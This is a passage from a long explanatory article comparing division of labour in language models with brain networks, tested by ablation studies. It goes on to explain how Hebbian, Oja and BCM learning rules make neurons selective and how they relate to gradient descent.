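Formal reasoning dominates the overall average, because its 20 tasks supply 380 of the 580 same-domain pairs. If each domain counted equally, the loss within domains would be 19.1 points rather than 25.9, while the loss across domains would hardly change. Some of the formal tasks are also closely related, such as the same kind of addition in digits and in words. These figures are very strong evidence for a separate language system but much weaker evidence for a separate social system, for which the difference was not statistically significant.

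The size of the losses also depends on what replaces the units' outputs. In the main experiment, the researchers replaced them with outputs from the altered version of the problem, which gives the model evidence for the wrong answer. When they used average values in one of the models, Qwen2.5-32B, the loss within formal reasoning shrank from 32.9 points to 8.0, and the loss within physical reasoning from 14.9 to 1.8. When they used zeros, the losses were 6.2 and 3.7 points. Losses in other domains stayed below one point with both averages and zeros, so the division remained, but the model could evidently solve most problems without the units.

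This matters for the comparison with brain damage, because a stroke removes tissue and doesn't make it send misleading signals. Han and colleagues cite patients whose damage to the left hemisphere profoundly impaired their language but spared their formal reasoning. The patients' loss of language was far greater than the loss Qwen2.5-32B suffered when its top units merely stopped contributing. A stroke also destroys much more than 0.1% of the brain's neurons, but a larger ablation of the same model was less specific. When Han and colleagues raised the share of ablated units to 5%, again with misleading values, the loss within domains rose from 18.3 points to 43.0, while the average loss across domains rose from 2.0 to 16.6.

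One example of Qwen2.5-32B's writing does look like a double dissociation. The researchers asked the model how a rubber band left in a hot car would differ from one kept at room temperature. When they set the top 5% of language units to zero, its answer had the physics right but contained grammatical errors. When they did the same to the physical-reasoning units, the answer was grammatical but the physics was wrong.

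Han and colleagues suggest that the models divide their work, even without a penalty for energy use, because this prevents interference. Predicting the next word near the end of a detective novel may take grammar, logic, physics and a grasp of people's motives at once, and the signals for these would corrupt one another if they used the same units. During learning, a weight change that improves arithmetic might also damage grammar. This explanation is plausible and would apply to brains as well, but the experiment doesn't test it, because every model faced the same mixture of demands.

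### Studies that found less division

Other research on language models has had more mixed results. *The LLM Language Network* (AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, 2025) used the neuroscientists' language localizer to find language-selective units in 18 models. Ablating these units impaired the models' language. EPFL, the Swiss institute where some of the researchers work, said in its announcement *New preprint* (2025) that the models also had units mirroring the brain's networks for reasoning about other minds and for demanding problems. However, Han and colleagues describe the evidence for those two abilities as mixed.

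Jamaa and colleagues, who included two of the same researchers, followed up the reasoning results in 11 language models and 5 models that also process images. To find social units, they contrasted ten stories about a person with a false belief with ten about a photograph that no longer matches the scene. To find units for demanding problems, they contrasted hard sums with easy ones. Ablating the selected units did no more damage than ablating random ones. On all three social tests, ablating the arithmetic units did more damage than ablating the social units. On a mathematics test, ablating the units with the lowest activity did the most damage. This may be because the "lowest" outputs include large negative numbers, which change a great deal when set to zero.

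These failures don't directly contradict Han and colleagues, because a localizer selects units by their responses, while attribution patching selects them by their estimated effect on the answer. Jamaa and colleagues also examined the outputs of whole transformer blocks rather than the hidden units inside them, and used only 20 short stories for the social contrast. Their results are mainly evidence against using localizers alone to find what a model depends on.

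*The LLM Language Network* faces a similar criticism even for language. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* points out that some units in language models have outputs up to 20 times larger than those of others in the same layer. A search for large differences in activity is likely to select these units, and disturbing them even slightly can ruin a model's performance. Ablating the selected units might therefore impair language by damaging the model in general. To answer this criticism, researchers need to show that the same ablation leaves other abilities intact, as Han and colleagues did.

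The same critics made their own comparison of five tasks about the form of language, such as verb agreement, with five about its use, such as keeping track of which object is in which box. They worked with five models of 2 to 8 billion parameters and looked for each task's circuit, the smallest set of connections between a model's components that suffices for the task. To test a circuit, they ran the model with every connection outside it carrying signals from an altered problem, and calculated

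faithfulness = (circuit's score − altered score) / (full model's score − altered score)

Suppose the full model's preference for the right verb is 0.8, and it falls to −0.7 when every connection carries the altered signals. A circuit that brings it back to 0.6 recovers 1.3 of the 1.5 lost, so its faithfulness is 87%, above the 85% that the researchers required.

Circuits for different form tasks overlapped little, though they should overlap heavily if models had a single language system like the brain's. The median Jaccard index was 0.15 between two form tasks, 0.11 between two use tasks, and 0.11 between one of each. Differences in circuit size lower the index. The smallest circuit the study mentions contained 0.71% of a model's connections and another contained 3.00%, so their index could not exceed 0.24 even if one lay entirely inside the other. But size alone does not explain why form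 tasks overlapped only slightly more with one another than with use tasks.

The division was clearer when the researchers ran one task's circuit on another task. Circuits for form did better on other form tasks than on use tasks, and the reverse was true of circuits for use. Two circuits can apparently do similar work through mostly different connections.

Han and colleagues found much more sharing among language tasks, which overlapped by 9.9% with each other and 1.0% with tasks from other domains. One reason may be that five of their eight language tasks test some kind of agreement, and three of those test the same kind, as in "this hat" and "these hats". Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2026) examined 67 grammatical phenomena in seven models and found that different types of agreement use the same units. Heavy overlap among agreement tasks is therefore expected, and is weaker evidence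 on whether all of grammar and word meaning share a system, as they seem to in the brain.

Another reason is that the circuit study treated each feed-forward block as one component, so it could not show whether two tasks used different units inside the same block. Han and colleagues found this arrangement, with the domains in the same layers but in largely different units.

The same problem affects Bhandari, Chen and Gao's *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities* (2025). They studied three versions of Llama, an open language model, and used pruning to estimate how much each module (a large block of weights) contributes to performance on sets of test questions. They labelled the questions with the skills required, linked skills to modules, and looked for communities of modules that serve similar skills. Each community had a distinctive mixture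 of skills, but the groupings of skills did not match psychologists' categories such as memory, language and social cognition. Retraining only the modules tied to a set of skills improved accuracy no more than retraining a random selection of the same size, and retraining all the modules worked best.

Bhandari and colleagues conclude that language models resemble the human brain less than they resemble the brains of birds and small mammals, whose specialised parts depend heavily on exchanges across the whole network. The comparison is loose, since it rests on a general description of those animals' brains rather than on recordings of them doing comparable tasks. The retraining test is also indirect, because a skill might depend on particular modules and still improve through changes elsewhere. The results are evidence against a division of work between large blocks of a model. But a block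 can contain units for several domains, so the results are compatible with a division at the smaller scale Han and colleagues examined.

### Selectivity without training, and dissociation without modules

Some of this structure might have little to do with learning a task, since Baek and colleagues found face-selective units in an untrained network. *Emergence of Emotion Selectivity in Deep Neural Networks* describes similar findings for number, in which units in untrained networks responded most to a particular quantity of items.

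A unit can become selective for a particular number simply by adding the outputs of other units. Suppose one unit's output rises with the number of dots in a picture and then levels off, giving 0, 2, 3, 3 and 3 for one to five dots, while another's starts level and then falls, giving 3, 3, 3, 2 and 0. A unit that adds the two gives 3, 5, 6, 5 and 3, so it responds most strongly to three dots without having been trained to count.

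This is a strong objection to any study that relies on selectivity alone. It is weaker against ablation studies, because an untrained network has no ability to lose. Han and colleagues also ran their analysis on a small version of GPT-2, which does well on the language tasks but fails the reasoning ones. In that model, the overlaps separated language from everything else but did not clearly separate the three kinds of reasoning. The finer division appeared only in models that could solve the reasoning problems. Training might still build on units that happened to be selective from the start, and a study of trained models can't rule that out.

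Critics of ablation include Plaut (1995), who challenged the assumption that a double dissociation reveals separate modules in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*. According to *Commentary on Thomas*, Plaut trained a network to derive a word's meaning from its spelling. Concrete words such as "chair" had more features of meaning than abstract ones such as "truth", so they benefited more from the recurrent connections, which help to complete a partial meaning. Abstract words depended more on the feed-forward connections. Damage to the feed-forward connections mainly impaired abstract words, and damage to the recurrent ones mainly impaired concrete words. A neurologist who saw two patients with these impairments would have inferred a separate module for each type of word, although the network had no such modules.

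*Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* adds a statistical problem. Random damage to a network with a single mechanism will sometimes hurt one ability more than another by chance. Suppose the difference between the losses on abilities A and B follows a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 5 points. Among 1,000 damaged copies, about 23 would lose at least 10 points more on A than on B, and about 23 would show the reverse. Anyone who published only one case of each would appear to have found a double dissociation.

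Han and colleagues averaged over every pair of tasks and found the same pattern in six models, so luck can't explain their results. Plaut's argument is harder to dismiss. The two sets of connections in his network contributed differently to the two types of word because the words differed in how many features they had, not because each set existed for one type. Similarly, the ablations show that some units matter much more for arithmetic than for judging emotions, but they don't show that those units are specialised for arithmetic as such. Chater sensibly concludes that a double dissociation is not general proof of separate systems, and that each case needs to be judged alongside other evidence.

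### Wording, answers and the choice of domains

Tasks in the same domain might share units only because they share vocabulary. Physical problems mention objects and materials, while social problems mention people and feelings, and units could respond to those topics without any reasoning. Han and colleagues tested this by grouping the tasks by how similar their wording was. The best of four measures, which compares the meanings of whole sentences, produced groups that matched the domains with a score of 0.39, compared with 0.78 for groups based on shared units. Tasks in the same domain also shared more units than the similarity of their wording predicted, whichever measure the researchers used.

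GPT-2 offers some further support, since it can represent the meanings of social and physical words but did not separate the two domains. However, it is an imperfect control because it usually gave the same answer to both versions of a reasoning problem. Attribution patching relies on the effect that the detail differing between the versions has on the answer. Because that effect was small, the method might have missed units for topics as well as units for reasoning.

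The comparisons of wording also cover only the questions, not the answers. Han and colleagues measured attribution at the last position before the answer, where a model computes its next word. The answer to most arithmetic tasks is a number, and the answer to several physical tasks is one of two words, given after a pair of worked examples. Part of the overlap within these domains could therefore come from units that help produce a certain kind of answer. Such units are unlikely to explain all of the overlap, because formal reasoning also includes tasks with answers such as "Yes" or "apple". The researchers also report that different types of task within a domain still shared more units than tasks from different domains.

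A more basic difficulty is that the boundaries of the domains are uncertain. Han and colleagues assigned each task to a brain network based on what neuroscientists know about that network, and they acknowledge that many of the tasks haven't been tested directly in people. Some assignments are debatable. For example, one "physical" problem is whether ice cream or a clothes hamper should go at the top of a backpack, which a person might answer from general knowledge without imagining any physical process. If scans showed that people use a different network for such tasks, the model's neat grouping would be evidence that it divides its work differently from the brain.

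Brain scans have linked understanding computer code mainly to the brain's network for demanding problems rather than to its language network, even though programs consist of words and symbols. In the language models, too, code shares units with mathematics. This agreement is better evidence that the models divide their work as brains do than a separation between grammar and emotions is, because the wording alone would not have predicted it. But Han and colleagues already knew the human result when they placed code in the formal domain.

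A decisive test would start with the model's predictions and then scan the brain. Han and colleagues propose using models to predict which brain networks a new task will engage. Researchers could choose tasks that no one has scanned, publish how a model's units group them, and then scan people doing them. The tasks should separate the rival explanations, for example by including arithmetic problems about people's feelings and social problems whose answer is a number. If the model groups tasks by topic or type of answer while the brain groups them by the reasoning required, the likeness is superficial. If both group the tasks in the same unexpected way, and other models trained from scratch do too, it would be hard to explain the agreement by the researchers' choice of domains. Scans would still show only which areas respond, so the strongest version would also test patients with damage to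 one of the networks on the same problems.

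## How Hebbian learning makes a neuron selective

Ablation can show that a division of labour exists, but not how learning produced it. The most influential account of how experience changes connections in the brain comes from the psychologist Donald Hebb. In his 1949 book *The Organization of Behavior*, he proposed that when cell A "repeatedly or persistently takes part in firing" cell B, a change in one or both cells makes A more effective at firing B.

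For the connection from neuron A to neuron B to strengthen, A has to help cause B's spike, so it has to fire just before B. The usual summary, "neurons that fire together, wire together", leaves out this condition. If a third cell makes A and B fire at the same instant, they fire together, but A has not helped cause B's spike. Hebb gave no rule for inhibitory connections or for what happens when B fires first.

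Baldi and Sadowski (2015), in *A Theory of Local Learning*, point out that Hebb's book contains no equations and that later uses of the word "Hebbian" mix two ideas. The first is locality, meaning that a connection changes using only information available at that connection, such as the activity of the two cells it joins. The second is that the change depends on the correlation between the two cells' activity. A rule that shrank every weight by 1% a day would be local but would not depend on correlation.

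### Why the plain rule runs away

The simplest formula for Hebb's idea is

Δ*w* = *η* × *y* × *x*

Here *x* and *y* are the activities of the sending and receiving neurons, Δ*w* is the change in the weight between them, and *η* is a small step size. Models usually express activity as a firing rate, often measured relative to its average, in which case it can be negative. They leave out the order of individual spikes, so the plain rule is closer to the slogan than to what Hebb wrote.

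Suppose a neuron has two inputs, and its output is *y* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂. The inputs tend to rise and fall together. The average of *x*₁² is 1, the average of *x*₂² is 1, and the average of *x*₁ × *x*₂ is 0.5. Over many inputs, the average changes are

Δ*w*₁ = *η*(*w*₁ + 0.5*w*₂) and Δ*w*₂ = *η*(0.5*w*₁ + *w*₂)

With *η* = 0.2 and starting weights of 1 and 0, learning goes as follows:

1. The weights change by 0.2 and 0.1, to 1.2 and 0.1.
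2. They change by 0.25 and 0.14, to 1.45 and 0.24.
3. They change by 0.31 and 0.19, to 1.76 and 0.43.

Larger weights produce a larger output, which produces larger changes to the weights, and nothing in the rule stops this growth. After 10 steps the weights are 8.2 and 5.6, and after 20 they are 98 and 92.

The ratio between the weights is more useful than their size. It was 12 to 1 after the first step but is almost 1 to 1 after the twentieth, so the weights now reflect that the inputs vary together. Similarly, when Baldi and Sadowski applied the rule to a single unit with images of handwritten digits as its input, the direction of the weights lined up with the average image while their size kept growing.

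### Oja's correction

In 1982 Erkki Oja found a way to keep the direction and stop the growth. The idea is to hold the length of the weight vector (the square root of the sum of the squared weights) at 1. After each plain Hebbian step, one could divide every weight by the new length. If the length was 1 before the step, its square afterwards is

1 + 2*ηy*(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂) + terms in *η*²

The bracket is just *y*, and the terms in *η*² are negligible when the step is small. The squared length is therefore about 1 + 2*ηy*², and the length about 1 + *ηy*². Dividing by this is almost the same as multiplying by 1 − *ηy*², which turns *w* + *ηyx* into roughly *w* + *ηyx* − *ηy*²*w*. The result is Oja's rule:

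Δ*w* = *η*(*yx* − *y*²*w*)

Dividing by the length of the weight vector would require each synapse to have information about all the others. Oja's rule needs only *x*, *y* and the synapse's own weight, so it remains local.

In the example, the average of *y*² is *w*₁² + *w*₁*w*₂ + *w*₂². Starting again from 1 and 0, the weights are 1.00 and 0.10 after one step, 0.79 and 0.62 after ten, and 0.72 and 0.70 after twenty. They settle at 0.71 and 0.71, where the Hebbian term and the decay term cancel. These final weights point along the inputs' first principal component, the direction in which the inputs vary most.

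The neuron is now selective. It outputs 1.41 when both inputs are 1, but 0 when one is 1 and the other is −1. The correlation between its inputs was enough to make it selective, without a task or labels.

### Why neurons that learn alone learn the same thing

Any other neuron with the same two inputs would settle on the same direction. Oja's rule explains how a neuron becomes selective, but by itself it does not explain how neurons become selective for different things.

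Suppose two neurons, A and B, receive the same pair of inputs. A face sets the inputs to 1 and 0.2, a house sets them to 0.2 and 1, and the two kinds of picture are equally common. A starts with weights of 0.8 and 0.6, and B with 0.6 and 0.8, so A responds slightly more to faces and B to houses. If each learns alone by Oja's rule, both end up with weights of 0.71 and 0.71 and respond equally to faces and houses.

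Now suppose that each neuron inhibits the other strongly enough that only the more active one fires. This is the most extreme form of lateral inhibition, called winner-take-all. The first face drives A at 0.92 and B at 0.76, so A fires and learns. B's output is 0, which makes both terms of Oja's rule 0, so its weights don't change. When the input is a house, B fires and learns, and A's weights don't change. A therefore learns only from faces, and its weights settle at 0.98 and 0.20, in proportion to the input that a face produces.

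The table gives how strongly each picture drives each neuron, before any inhibition:

| | A, face | A, house | B, face | B, house |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before learning | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| After each learns alone | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| After learning with inhibition | 1.02 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 1.02 |

With the inhibition still in place, neuron A fires only for faces, so its selectivity index is 1. Without the inhibition, the index would still be about 0.44. A small chance difference in the starting weights determined which neuron became selective for which category. The rule predicts that a face neuron will form but not where, so explaining topography requires the further constraints described earlier.

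Under strict winner-take-all, a neuron that never wins never learns. *Hebbian Learning with Global Direction* (Hua, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a softer competition in which every neuron learns a little and the most active learns most. The shares are calculated with the softmax function, which turns a set of numbers into fractions that add up to 1. With a typical setting, driving A at 0.92 and B at 0.76 would give A 83% of the learning and B 17%.

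The inhibition can itself be learned. An anti-Hebbian rule makes the connection between two neurons more inhibitory whenever both are active. Before learning, each picture in the example activates both neurons, and the product of their activities is 0.92 × 0.76 = 0.70, so the inhibition grows. Once each picture activates only one of them, the product is 0 and the inhibition stops growing. In *Unsupervised Local Plasticity in a Multi-Frequency VisNet Hierarchy*, Fatan Serj, Parraga and Otazu (2026) used such a rule in an image network that learned without labels. Removing the rule lowered accuracy by 5.5 percentage points, more than removing any other component they tested.

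### Competition within one neuron

Elie Bienenstock, Leon Cooper and Paul Munro proposed a different kind of competition in 1982, now called the BCM rule. The competition is between the input patterns that reach one neuron. A common form is

Δ*w* = *η* × *y*(*y* − *θ*) × *x*

The threshold *θ* follows the recent average of *y*². Active inputs strengthen when the neuron's output is above the threshold and weaken when the output is positive but below it.

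A neuron might respond at 1.1 to faces and 0.9 to houses, again equally common. The threshold is (1.21 + 0.81)/2 = 1.01, so *y*(*y* − *θ*) is about +0.10 for a face and −0.10 for a house. The preference therefore grows until the neuron responds at 2 to faces and 0 to houses. The threshold is then (4 + 0)/2 = 2, and neither picture changes the weights. The threshold also prevents runaway growth, because doubling the output quadruples *θ*.

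BCM neurons can become selective without inhibiting one another, but they won't necessarily become selective for different categories. Two neurons with opposite starting preferences will do so, but if both start with a slight preference for faces, both become face neurons and neither responds to houses. A population that has to cover every category still needs either very varied starting weights or some interaction between its neurons.

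### Evidence from synapses

Synapses change in roughly the way Hebb proposed. In 1973 Tim Bliss and Terje Lømo reported that brief bursts of rapid stimulation strengthened synapses in a rabbit's hippocampus for hours, an effect now called long-term potentiation. At many synapses it depends on a receptor that opens fully only when the sending cell has released its transmitter and the receiving cell is already strongly active. The receptor could plausibly detect the coincidence that the plain rule requires.

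Later experiments controlled the timing of single spikes and found that many synapses strengthen if the sending neuron fires a few milliseconds before the receiving one, and weaken if it fires a few milliseconds after. This effect, called spike-timing-dependent plasticity, supports Hebb's causal wording over the slogan, but it also includes weakening, which Hebb did not describe. Serena Dudek and Mark Bear found support for the BCM rule in 1992, when they showed that slow stimulation weakened synapses in the hippocampus that faster stimulation would strengthen.

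The best-known evidence that such changes alter selectivity comes from ocular dominance, the degree to which a neuron in the visual cortex prefers one eye. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel closed one eye of young kittens for weeks or months. Afterwards, most neurons in the primary visual cortex responded only to the eye that had stayed open. Competitive Hebbian learning explains this well, because only the open eye's signals were strong enough to help fire the neurons.

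Oja's rule and the BCM rule make different predictions about how the closed eye loses its influence. Under Oja's rule, weights decay whenever the receiving neuron is active, so a silent eye should lose its connections faster than an eye that still sends random activity. Under the BCM rule, a weight changes only if its input is active, so random activity should speed up the loss. In 1999 Cynthia Rittenhouse and colleagues compared kittens that had one eyelid closed, which left the retina somewhat active, with kittens that had one eye silenced by a drug. The closed but active eye lost more of its influence, which favours the BCM rule.

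Most experiments on long-term potentiation use artificial stimulation, and its role in normal learning is harder to establish. *Long-term potentiation*, a review written 50 years after the discovery, concludes that the role of plasticity depends on the circuit. Even within the hippocampus, potentiation at one set of synapses appears to support learning about events when there is no reward, while at another it may support learning from reward. A Hebbian change at a synapse is therefore compatible with several kinds of learning, including kinds that need more information than the activity of the two connected cells provides.

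### Other signals and other timescales

Some of this information comes from neuromodulators, chemicals such as dopamine that affect many neurons at once. Hua and colleagues describe evidence that dopamine can determine whether Hebbian plasticity happens at all, and can reverse its direction, so that activity that would have weakened a synapse strengthens it. Theorists call rules of this kind three-factor rules:

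Δ*w* = *η* × *m* × (Hebbian term)

If *m* is 0, nothing changes, and if it is negative, the change reverses. A neuron can then become selective for something because it led to a reward, even if it was rare. But if every neuron receives the same *m*, those that helped get the same feedback as those that just happened to be active. In an account by MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences, MIT neuroscientist Mark Harnett calls this kind of learning workable but inefficient.

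Other forms of plasticity do not fit Hebb's description at all. In 2017 Jeffrey Magee and colleagues identified behavioural-timescale plasticity in the hippocampus. Its trigger is a plateau potential, a long-lasting electrical event in a neuron's dendrites, the branches that receive most of its inputs. According to *Synaptic plasticity through a naturalistic lens*, a single plateau can strengthen inputs that were active seconds earlier or later, even if the two cells were not active together. The plain rule predicts no change in this case, because it multiplies *x* by *y*, and *y* was zero when the input arrived. One plateau can make a hippocampal neuron selective for a place, whereas the neurons in the examples above needed many repetitions.

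A single neuron can also follow more than one learning rule. William Wright, Nathan Hedrick and Takaki Komiyama tracked individual synapses in the motor cortex of mice learning a movement. According to the abstract of their study in *Science*, reproduced in Carboncopies Foundation's *Distinct synaptic plasticity rules across dendritic compartments* (2025), synapses on the basal dendrites, near the cell body, strengthened when they were active at the same time as the neuron's spikes. Synapses on the apical dendrites, which extend towards the surface of the cortex, strengthened when they were active together with neighbouring synapses. Blocking the neuron's spikes reduced strengthening on the basal dendrites but not on the apical ones.

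Hebb's condition that A must help to fire B therefore fits the basal synapses but not the apical ones. UC San Diego's *Groundbreaking Study Uncovers How Our Brain Learns* reports that the finding surprised the researchers, who do not yet know what a neuron gains from using several rules at once.

Learning can also affect a neuron's apical and basal dendrites differently. In *Dendritic Compartmentalization of Learning-Related Plasticity*, Godenzini, Shai and Palmer (2022) trained mice to fear a sound. In auditory cortex neurons, responses to sound grew stronger in the tuft, the far end of the apical dendrites, but not in the basal dendrites. The extra tuft activity made the neurons fire more. A model that gives each neuron one output and one learning rule cannot represent this difference.

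### Signals that differ from neuron to neuron

Backpropagation gives every hidden unit its own error signal, and neuroscientists long doubted that the brain could deliver such precise feedback. The possibility was also hard to test, because nobody knows whether a particular neuron's activity should rise or fall when an animal learns an ordinary skill.

In *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task*, Francioni, Tang and colleagues (2025) decided for themselves how each neuron would affect the task. In each of six mice, they chose eight or ten neurons in the retrosplenial cortex, near the back of the brain, and divided them at random into two groups. Activity in the first group turned a striped pattern on a screen towards a target angle, and activity in the second turned it away. The mouse received sugar water when the pattern reached the target,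 so to earn the reward it had to make the first group more active relative to the second. The error was the pattern's distance from the target angle.

While the mice learned, the researchers recorded the same events near each neuron's cell body and further up its apical dendrite. They fitted a line to predict the size of the dendritic signal from that of the signal near the cell body, then subtracted the prediction from the actual dendritic signal to measure what the dendrite added. For example, if the line predicts 5 and the dendritic signal is 7, the dendrite has amplified the event by 2.

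When the error was falling, dendrites in the helpful group amplified events and dendrites in the unhelpful group weakened them; both effects reversed when the error was rising. All six mice showed this pattern, and it held when the comparison included only neurons whose cell bodies had been equally active in both periods. A single broadcast signal such as dopamine would have pushed both groups in the same direction if it acted the same way on every cell.

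Francioni and colleagues then activated inhibitory cells that suppress the apical dendrites. The opposite signals disappeared, and the mice failed to learn normally. This is good evidence that learning depends on dendritic activity, but weaker evidence that it depends on the error signal in particular, because the inhibition also made the neurons active less often. The researchers did not measure synapses, and they leave open whether the signals change synaptic weights or only affect activity at the time. The signals also tracked how fast the error was changing rather than its size, unlike those in standard backpropagation. Still, the result makes it harder to argue that the cortex learns only from correlations and broadcast rewards.

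### What purely local learning cannot find

There is a mathematical reason to expect signals of this kind. Baldi and Sadowski considered networks in which each hidden weight changes according to its own value and the activity of the two neurons it connects, and only the output layer receives the right answers. They call this deep local learning, and it covers the plain Hebbian rule, Oja's rule and any other formula that uses the same information.

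Suppose two copies of a network start with the same weights and learn from the same photographs in the same order. One is trained to identify the main object in each photograph, and the other to classify the photograph as taken by day or by night. Under a purely local rule, their hidden layers end up identical, because the correct answers never reach those layers. The best hidden weights for the two tasks are almost certainly different, so at least one copy must end up with weights that are worse than the best for its task.

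The general argument uses the gradient, which has to be zero at any set of weights that small changes cannot improve. For a hidden weight, the gradient is

average over examples of (backpropagated error of the receiving unit × activity of the sending unit)

The error depends on the right answers and on the weights in later layers, so weights that make the average zero must usually depend on the right answers too. Under deep local learning, the hidden weights depend only on the inputs, so they generally cannot make the average zero.

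Baldi and Sadowski assume a feedforward network with smooth activation and error functions, though they say the argument extends to units that switch abruptly on and off. The phrase "in most cases" excludes problems so simple that the output layer can solve them whatever the hidden weights are, and data constructed so that the best hidden weights happen to depend only on the inputs. They concede that because of this phrase, the proof is not fully mathematically precise.

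Baldi and Sadowski's most important assumption is that the hidden layers get no information about the answers. The cortex has many feedback connections, and the dendritic signals in mice may be one way such information arrives. A synapse that combined these signals with its own activity would still be following a local rule, and Baldi and Sadowski accept that such rules can find good deep weights. Their result also concerns the best possible weights, and brains may manage with weights that are only good. The result is therefore evidence against correlations alone as an explanation of any specialisation that depends on the task rather than on regularities in the input, but not against Hebbian learning in the brain generally.

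Local learning can be useful even when it does not find the best weights. In Baldi and Sadowski's simulations, a single unit trained with a Hebbian rule could learn 104 of the 256 possible yes-or-no functions of three yes-or-no inputs. With an extra layer that learned without being given the correct answers, the network could learn all 256. Baldi and Sadowski warned that this success would not carry over to harder problems, and reported that every purely local scheme they tried on handwritten digits had failed.

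### How far Hebbian networks scale

Later networks did better than that warning suggests. Dmitry Krotov and John Hopfield (2019) trained a layer of hidden units without labels, using competition to decide which units learn from each input. *Supervised Hebbian Class Networks* (Loverich, 2026) cites their work as a precedent. SoftHebb, which Adrien Journé and colleagues published in 2023, stacked several layers that learn by soft competition, followed by a classifier trained with labels. It reached about 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories. According to *Advancing the Biological Plausibility and Efficacy of Hebbian Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025), earlier Hebbian networks had reached 72% with one layer and strict winner-take-all, and 60% with five layers and a different rule.

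The gap with backpropagation widens on harder tasks. Hua and colleagues found that SoftHebb was 6.6 points behind backpropagation on CIFAR-10 with the same network design. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories, it scored 26.1%, compared with 58.8% for backpropagation. They add that SoftHebb depends on rapidly widening layers and an unusual activation function, and that changing the design can make a deep network perform worse than a single layer. *Constrained Hebbian Learning Supports Efficient Representational Allocation under Structural Constraints* (2026) also reports that strictly local Hebbian rules do not scale reliably to deeper networks. We would expect these results if the hidden layers lacked information that matters more on harder tasks, but the results do not prove that this is the cause.

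Fatan Serj and colleagues reached 80.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 without using labels to train the inner layers. A version with only a plain Hebbian rule reached 71.0%. Part of their system is fixed in advance, including edge and colour filters modelled on early vision. With those filters and no learning in the inner layers, accuracy was 61.4%. Most of the improvement over guessing (10%) therefore comes from the built-in structure, and local learning adds about 19 points.

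Other recent networks supply information about the answers, in two quite different forms:

| Network | What guides the hidden layers | CIFAR-10 accuracy | Backpropagation comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| SoftHebb | Inputs only | 80.4% | 87.0% |
| Fatan Serj and colleagues | Inputs only | 80.1% | 85.8% |
| Loverich | Inputs and a signal for each category | 80.7% | None |
| Hua and colleagues | Inputs and the sign of each weight's gradient | 86.4% | 87.0% |

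Loverich assigns every hidden unit to a category before training. If the network misclassifies a picture, or classifies it correctly by too small a margin, active units assigned to the correct category strengthen their connections through a Hebbian update. Active units assigned to the highest-scoring wrong category weaken theirs. The method does not backpropagate error through the layers. Because the units' specialisations are set in advance, the network's accuracy shows that Hebbian updates can use specialised units, but not that they can create them. The network is also no more accurate than the networks whose hidden layers had no access to labels, despite having about 56 million weights, compared with 1.2 million in Fatan Serj and colleagues' system.

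Hua and colleagues come much closer to backpropagation's accuracy because they use part of it. A competitive version of Oja's rule determines how much each weight changes, and the sign of the backpropagated gradient determines whether it goes up or down. With this method, a 50-layer ResNet scored 73.1% on ImageNet, compared with 76.0% for ordinary backpropagation. They present the sign as a stand-in for neuromodulators, but each weight gets its own sign, whereas a neuromodulator reaches many neurons at once.

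To check whether the Hebbian part helps, Hua and colleagues also trained networks with the signs alone, changing every weight by the same amount. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 86.4% to 81.0% in the SoftHebb design, and from 86.7% to 63.2% in a 20-layer network. The sizes from Oja's rule therefore worked much better than equal sizes. The test left out the refinements that engineers normally add to sign-based training, so it does not show that Hebbian sizes are better than those the gradient itself would give.

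## Whether gradient-trained networks learn in a Hebbian way

Hebbian learning and gradient descent use almost the same formula. Take a connection that carries the output *x* of one unit to a second unit, whose total before the nonlinearity is *y*. The two updates are

Hebbian rule: Δ*w* = *η* × *y* × *x*

gradient descent: Δ*w* = *η* × *e* × *x*

Here *e* is the receiving unit's error signal, the rate at which the network's error falls as *y* rises. For an output unit trained on squared error, *e* is the target minus *y*. For a hidden unit, backpropagation computes *e*. Because of this resemblance, *Curl Descent* (Ninou, Kadmon and Cayco-Gajic, 2025) describes gradient descent as a supervised "Hebbian-like" rule.

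Suppose an output unit has an input of 2 and a weight of 0.5, so that *y* is 1, and the step size is 0.1. The changes to the weight depend on the target as follows:

| Target | Error signal | Hebbian change | Gradient change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | +0.2 | +0.4 |
| 1 | 0 | +0.2 | 0 |
| 0 | −1 | +0.2 | −0.2 |

The two rules change the weight in the same direction when the output is too low and in opposite directions when it is too high. The Hebbian change is the same in every row because its formula does not include the target. The gradient update expands to (target × *x*) − (*y* × *x*). The first term is a Hebbian update with the target in place of the unit's own activity. The second is Hebb's rule with a minus sign, known as an anti-Hebbian update, and it stops the weight from growing once the output is right.

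The resemblance extends to the finished weights. In *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited*, Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2022) show that the weights of a layer trained by plain gradient descent equal its initial weights plus a sum, over every training example, of the error signal times the input. The weights of a plain Hebbian layer take the same form, with activity in place of the error signal. Either layer therefore responds to a new input according to how similar it is to past inputs, and if the new input is at right angles to all of them, the response depends only on the initial weights. A trained layer that behaves like a store of associations could therefore have been produced by either rule.

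### Why weight decay makes learning look Hebbian

Koplow, Poggio and Ziyin (2026), in *Ubiquity of Emergent Hebbian Dynamics in Regularized Learning*, found a less obvious connection. They split each weight's change into a learning signal, which for gradient descent is the *e* × *x* part, and weight decay:

change = learning signal − *γw*

where *γ* is the strength of the decay. For one unit with several inputs, the argument goes as follows:

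1. Near the end of training the weights barely change on average, so the average learning signal for each weight is about *γw*.
2. The average Hebbian update for the first weight is the average of *y* × *x*₁, for the second the average of *y* × *x*₂, and so on.
3. To compare the two directions, multiply the learning signal by the Hebbian update for each weight and add the results. A positive sum means that the directions are less than 90 degrees apart. The sum is *γ* × the average of *y* × (*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + …).
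4. The bracket is *y*, so the sum is *γ* × the average of *y*². This is positive unless the unit's total is always zero.

Decay keeps shrinking the weights, so a learning signal that balances it has to keep enlarging them, as the Hebbian rule does. The four steps don't require the learning signal to come from gradient descent, or even to reduce the error. For gradient descent, Koplow and colleagues also derive that if the inputs to the layer all have about the same overall size, the learning signal and the Hebbian update tend to agree on individual examples as well as on average.

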